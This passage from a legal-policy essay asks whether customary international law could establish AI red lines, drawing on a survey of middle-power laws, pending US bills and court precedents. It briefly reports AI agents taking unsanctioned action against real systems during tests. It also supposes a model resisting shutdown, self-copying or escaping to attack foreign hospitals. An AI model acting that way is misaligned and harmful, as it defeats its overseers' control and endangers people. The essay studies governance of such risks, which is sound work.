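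Even a domestic ban is weak evidence of a rule of international law. Nearly every country punishes burglary, but hardly anyone would say that countries do so out of an obligation to other states. Much the same is true of a parliament that bans self-copying AI to protect its own citizens. The ban would support a customary red line only if the government also said that states have an obligation to one another to prohibit such systems, and domestic politics gives it little reason to say so.

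### What twenty middle powers have prohibited

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, looked for such laws in the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Britain, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and Peru. They define a "middle power" as a jurisdiction that influences how others use and regulate AI but hosts no company training frontier models. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched statute books, official gazettes and regulators' websites for rules aimed at general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. They recorded each provision separately, noting whether it was binding and whom it addressed, and also recorded when a full search found nothing. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

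The 101 documents contained 382 provisions. Only 85 of these, or 22%, were binding law in force, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provisions in force. Of the 127 provisions that prohibited something, 90 banned a use of AI, 24 banned a capability and 13 banned a harmful outcome. About half of the bans on uses were binding, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. Campaigns such as the Global Call, which concentrate on what a system can do, therefore have less binding law to draw on.

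The results by subject look like this:

| Proposed red-line area | National prohibitions found |
|---|---|
| Manipulation, and harm to children | Many, often binding |
| Surveillance and the replacement of judges | Fifteen, at least eight of them in the EU's AI Act |
| Loss of human control over AI | A few, nearly three-quarters of them in documents from the United Arab Emirates |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | One |
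| Offensive hacking ability | None |
| AI running critical infrastructure by itself | None |
| Autonomous weapons | Not studied |

National practice is most limited where the potential harm is most serious. Schwab and colleagues attribute this to the laws that already existed. Criminal and online safety laws already covered much of the conduct in the first row, so governments could simply extend them to AI. They had no comparable laws to extend to a model that resists being switched off.

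The few rules on loss of control also vary widely. Emirati ethics documents state that AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales addresses emergency shut-off switches and limits on self-copying, India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and an EU code specifies when developers should not proceed. No two of these share a threshold, but custom requires reasonably consistent practice. More than half of all the prohibitions also do not specify who should detect violations.

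The single entry on weapons of mass destruction probably understates how much law applies, because the researchers counted only provisions aimed at general-purpose AI. Making nerve gas is the same crime whether a person uses a chatbot or a textbook. But a law against making nerve gas does not forbid a company to train a model that could explain how to do it, and no older crime covers loss of control.

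The study also left out defence, the United States and China, and it warns against generalising from its deliberately chosen sample. It may understate how much governments can achieve without statutes. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Guidance can count as state practice, but a recommendation is poor evidence that anyone feels legally bound.

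Schwab and colleagues asked whether national law could provide a basis for an international agreement on red lines, and concluded that it largely could not. That conclusion should apply more strongly to custom, because custom has to develop from what states already do, while negotiators can write a rule that no country has tried.

### The bills before Congress

American law could affect whether custom forms around AI red lines more than the law of any middle power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on advanced AI that were before Congress as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act is the mildest and would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

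The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. It would also let the government limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. Such a ban would be close to a red line on a capability. Most of the bill's measures, however, would take 18 months to start.

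Some senators have wanted to go further. In September, Bernie Sanders was calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that colleagues did not expect that proposal or two others to advance soon.

A pending bill is very weak evidence of American practice because it shows only what some legislators want. If one of the three passed, it would be practice by the state whose conduct matters most, but other governments could still doubt that Washington saw it as an international duty. The outline of the SAFE AI Act came out on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), the same day President Trump told foreign leaders that his government opposed robust regulation. Under the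 International Law Commission's conclusions, a state's practice may be given less weight when it varies, and a law passed over a president's objections might well be discounted for that reason.

The executive branch is already involved in overseeing AI developers, whatever Congress does. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as formalising the Trump administration's current practice. They also report that the White House's AI task force gave leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If officials are deciding which models are released, their decisions are state practice. But approvals may help establish what is permitted as much as refusals help establish a ban.

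### An open strike and a hidden model

Suppose a country uses drones that choose their own targets in battle, publishes the footage and announces that the laws of war allow this. The enemy government has seen the drones, lost soldiers to them and heard a definite legal claim. Under Conclusion 10(3), silence can be evidence of acceptance if a state was able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Both conditions hold here, so if the enemy said nothing about the drones' autonomy for years, a court could reasonably infer that it accepted them as lawful. Governments outside the war have less reason to respond, and the 98 that supported binding rules in Geneva have already expressed concern.

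When states act openly, silence from other states can quickly make the conduct lawful. Manfred Lachs, a judge on the International Court of Justice, recalled in a 1969 dissent that states had sent the first satellites over other countries without asking permission. Nobody protested, and the freedom to orbit soon became law. Everyone could see the satellites, and the launching states were plainly acting as if they had a right to do this. By the same logic, governments that ignored the drones would be helping to make them lawful rather than helping to establish a red line against them.

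Suppose an AI company trains a model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Experts and many governments agree that the model crosses a danger threshold. The company keeps it on its own servers and uses it for research.

Foreign governments are unlikely to know what unreleased AI models can do. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had any meaningful insight into these models' capabilities. A foreign ministry in Nairobi or Lima has little chance of learning what Congress cannot learn about American companies. Some information is disclosed voluntarily. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers described AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests, with the institute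 alone counting nineteen such events. But among the twenty jurisdictions, only EU law required developers to report serious incidents.

Even if the model became public knowledge, other governments' silence would be very weak evidence of their legal views. As with a leaked cyber operation, the home government would still have claimed nothing, and because the model has not harmed anyone abroad, it is hard to say whose rights it affects. The home government's own silence would also be weak evidence if it learned about the model from a newspaper.

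Once a regulator tests the model and publishes a decision that the company may keep using it, other states have an official act to respond to. They can reasonably ask whether its government thinks any country may allow such a model. A licensing system like the one in the MONITOR Act could produce many such decisions, but foreign governments would be no better informed if the regulator kept them secret to protect company information.

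AI used for hacking is more like the hidden model than the drone. Scholars at a November 2025 workshop, described in the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), observed that AI makes intrusions harder for victims to detect, partly because malicious software can now rewrite its own code. Victims may therefore have even less to protest publicly than victims of earlier attacks did.

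Secrecy at least keeps a future red line from being lost through states' silence, but it also prevents the protests that would help establish one.

### Do the United States and China have a veto?

The idea that some states matter more to a customary rule comes from the *North Sea Continental Shelf* judgment of 1969. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to draw their seabed boundaries with West Germany by equidistance, along a line on which every point is equally far from the two states' nearest coasts. West Germany had not ratified the 1958 treaty containing this method, so the other two argued that it had become custom. The court held that practice must be "both extensive and virtually uniform" and must include the states "whose interests are specially affected", and found that the practice of using equidistance did not meet this standard.

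The specially affected states for a rule about training the most powerful AI models must include the United States and China, just as those for a rule about dividing the seabed are plainly the states with coasts. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of China's, which are the next best. If neither country followed a limit on training, it would be hard to call other states' compliance a general practice, because most of them have no such models to limit.

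The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons leads to a similar result. Some states argued that decades of non-use reflected a legal duty. The nuclear powers answered that they had refrained only because they had not needed to use the weapons, and they and their allies still relied on the threat of using them. The court thought this reliance on deterrence was holding back the development of a specific ban. Stephen Schwebel, an American judge who dissented on other points, stressed that this was the practice of five major powers with many allies, not of a "lone and secondary persistent objector".

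If 150 countries declared a red line while the United States, China and their partners kept building what it prohibited, a court would probably find the same kind of division. Together, the states that kept building would have something close to a veto in practice, although the law does not give any single state one. If only the United States or only China objected, a rule might still form but exempt the objector, which would be a poor outcome for a rule meant to restrain the countries most able to break it.

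There are good objections to giving powerful states this much weight. The International Law Commission warns in its commentary that "specially affected" does not refer to a state's relative power. The term covers states likely to be concerned by a rule as well as those most active in the field. For foreign investment, the Commission considers the countries that receive the money as well as those that send it. Mohamed Shahabuddeen, another judge in the nuclear case, argued that when a weapon could destroy every state, whether a state is affected depends on the consequences of the weapon's use, not on who owns it. An engineered virus would spread beyond the country whose AI model helped to design it, so by this reasoning Kenya is as specially affected as the United States.

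The concept can also give a state more influence over a rule the more it does what the rule would forbid. In 2006 two senior American government lawyers told the Red Cross that specially affected states were those with a "distinctive history of participation". Applied to the laws of war, this definition gives the most influence to the states that have fought the most. Dire Tladi, a South African member of the International Law Commission, objected to the concept during its debates, but a colleague replied that he did not find it "particularly problematic", according to the Commission's record.

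These objections show that the views of countries exposed to the risk should count fully, but not that a court could ignore what the two leading AI powers do, because practice that leaves out most of the activity is not general under any definition.

The same reasoning can also help a red line, because a rule that both the United States and China accept has overcome its largest obstacle. Human control over nuclear launches is the best candidate, since both countries have already endorsed it politically. But every nuclear power would count as a specially affected state for that rule, so support from those two alone would not be enough.

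### What a treaty could add

Custom is also a poor way to make detailed rules. The method at issue in *North Sea Continental Shelf* can be stated in one sentence, but a useful limit on AI training would need numerical thresholds, inspectors and a way to update the thresholds.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that shows what this might involve. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with current methods could kill everyone. The treaty would ban new training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations in total, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end AI chips, worth about $500,000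 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips, at least at first, and a council led by the United States and China would govern the arrangement.

Custom has little chance of settling on a threshold for training compute by itself. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. South Korea uses 10<sup>26</sup>, as one of three conditions that a model must meet. The draft treaty's limit is 10<sup>24</sup>, a hundred times lower than South Korea's figure and low enough to prohibit another training run the size of the one behind the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

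Any computing limit states chose would also go out of date, because better methods keep producing stronger models from the same amount of computing. A council can lower a limit at its next meeting, but custom changes only when states begin to act differently, which can at first look like breaking the rule.

A treaty can also let its members withdraw. Finke recommends limits for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing them. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances by giving four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. States cannot withdraw from custom in this way. A government unsure about AI's benefits might accept a limit it can withdraw from but refuse a permanent one. The disadvantage is that a government may want to leave just when its models are becoming dangerous.

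None of this avoids the problem of the two leading states. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and in November 2026 consensus rules let a few governments keep even the word "negotiate" out of the mandate on autonomous weapons. Other countries could make a treaty among themselves, but it would bind only them. Their compliance would also be weak evidence of custom. In *North Sea Continental Shelf* the court disregarded much of the practice it was shown because the states had joined the 1958 treaty, or soon would, and were presumably just applying it. To build custom, members of an AI treaty would have to say that its rules bind non-members too, and some non-members would have to follow them.

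### Applying older rules to AI

Older general rules apply to AI without a new treaty or new state practice. The workshop that the Lieber Institute describes concluded that AI does not change cyber operations enough to take them outside existing law, although some participants thought the speed and scale of these operations might eventually overwhelm states. Unresolved disputes about the older rules also extend to AI. Participants returned to the question of whether data is an "object" that the laws of war protect, which matters more now that attackers can corrupt an AI system by tampering with the data it learns from.

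The court found no specific ban on nuclear weapons but held that using them would generally violate the laws of armed conflict. The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided it. The court could not say whether using them would also be unlawful in extreme self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. States that cannot agree to ban an AI system may likewise find that existing law already forbids most of the ways they would use it.

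In peacetime the most promising older rule is due diligence. If a company's model escaped and attacked hospitals abroad, the victims would have to show that the company's government knew of the danger. That would often be difficult today, but it would be much easier if the government's own evaluators had tested the model and warned about it, as they might under the SAFE AI Act. However, the United States does not accept that due diligence is yet binding in cyberspace. Because the duty concerns harm to other states, it also probably would not prohibit training a dangerous model that never left the company's servers, so a red line on capability would still need new law.

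### Events that would favour each forecast

The forecast of silence would be more credible if governments started regulating AI at home without mentioning any duty to other countries, for example through an American licensing law justified only by public safety. A serious cross-border incident, such as a company's model breaking into foreign networks, would also support the forecast if the victim states called it "irresponsible" and imposed sanctions without naming a rule. So would continued silence about autonomy after drone strikes.

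The strongest evidence for the forecast that states will argue openly would be one government telling another that it had broken a named rule by building, using or failing to stop an AI system. A published American or Chinese view on whether states must restrain their own companies would be nearly as strong, even if the view was that they need not. That view would, however, make a customary rule requiring such restraint less likely to form, because a major state would have openly rejected it.

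The recommendation on autonomous weapons due after the 2028 meetings will also test these forecasts. A binding protocol would be strong evidence for the forecast that states will argue openly. A non-binding framework could fit either forecast, and the useful evidence would then be whether the states that preferred it explained what they think the law already requires.
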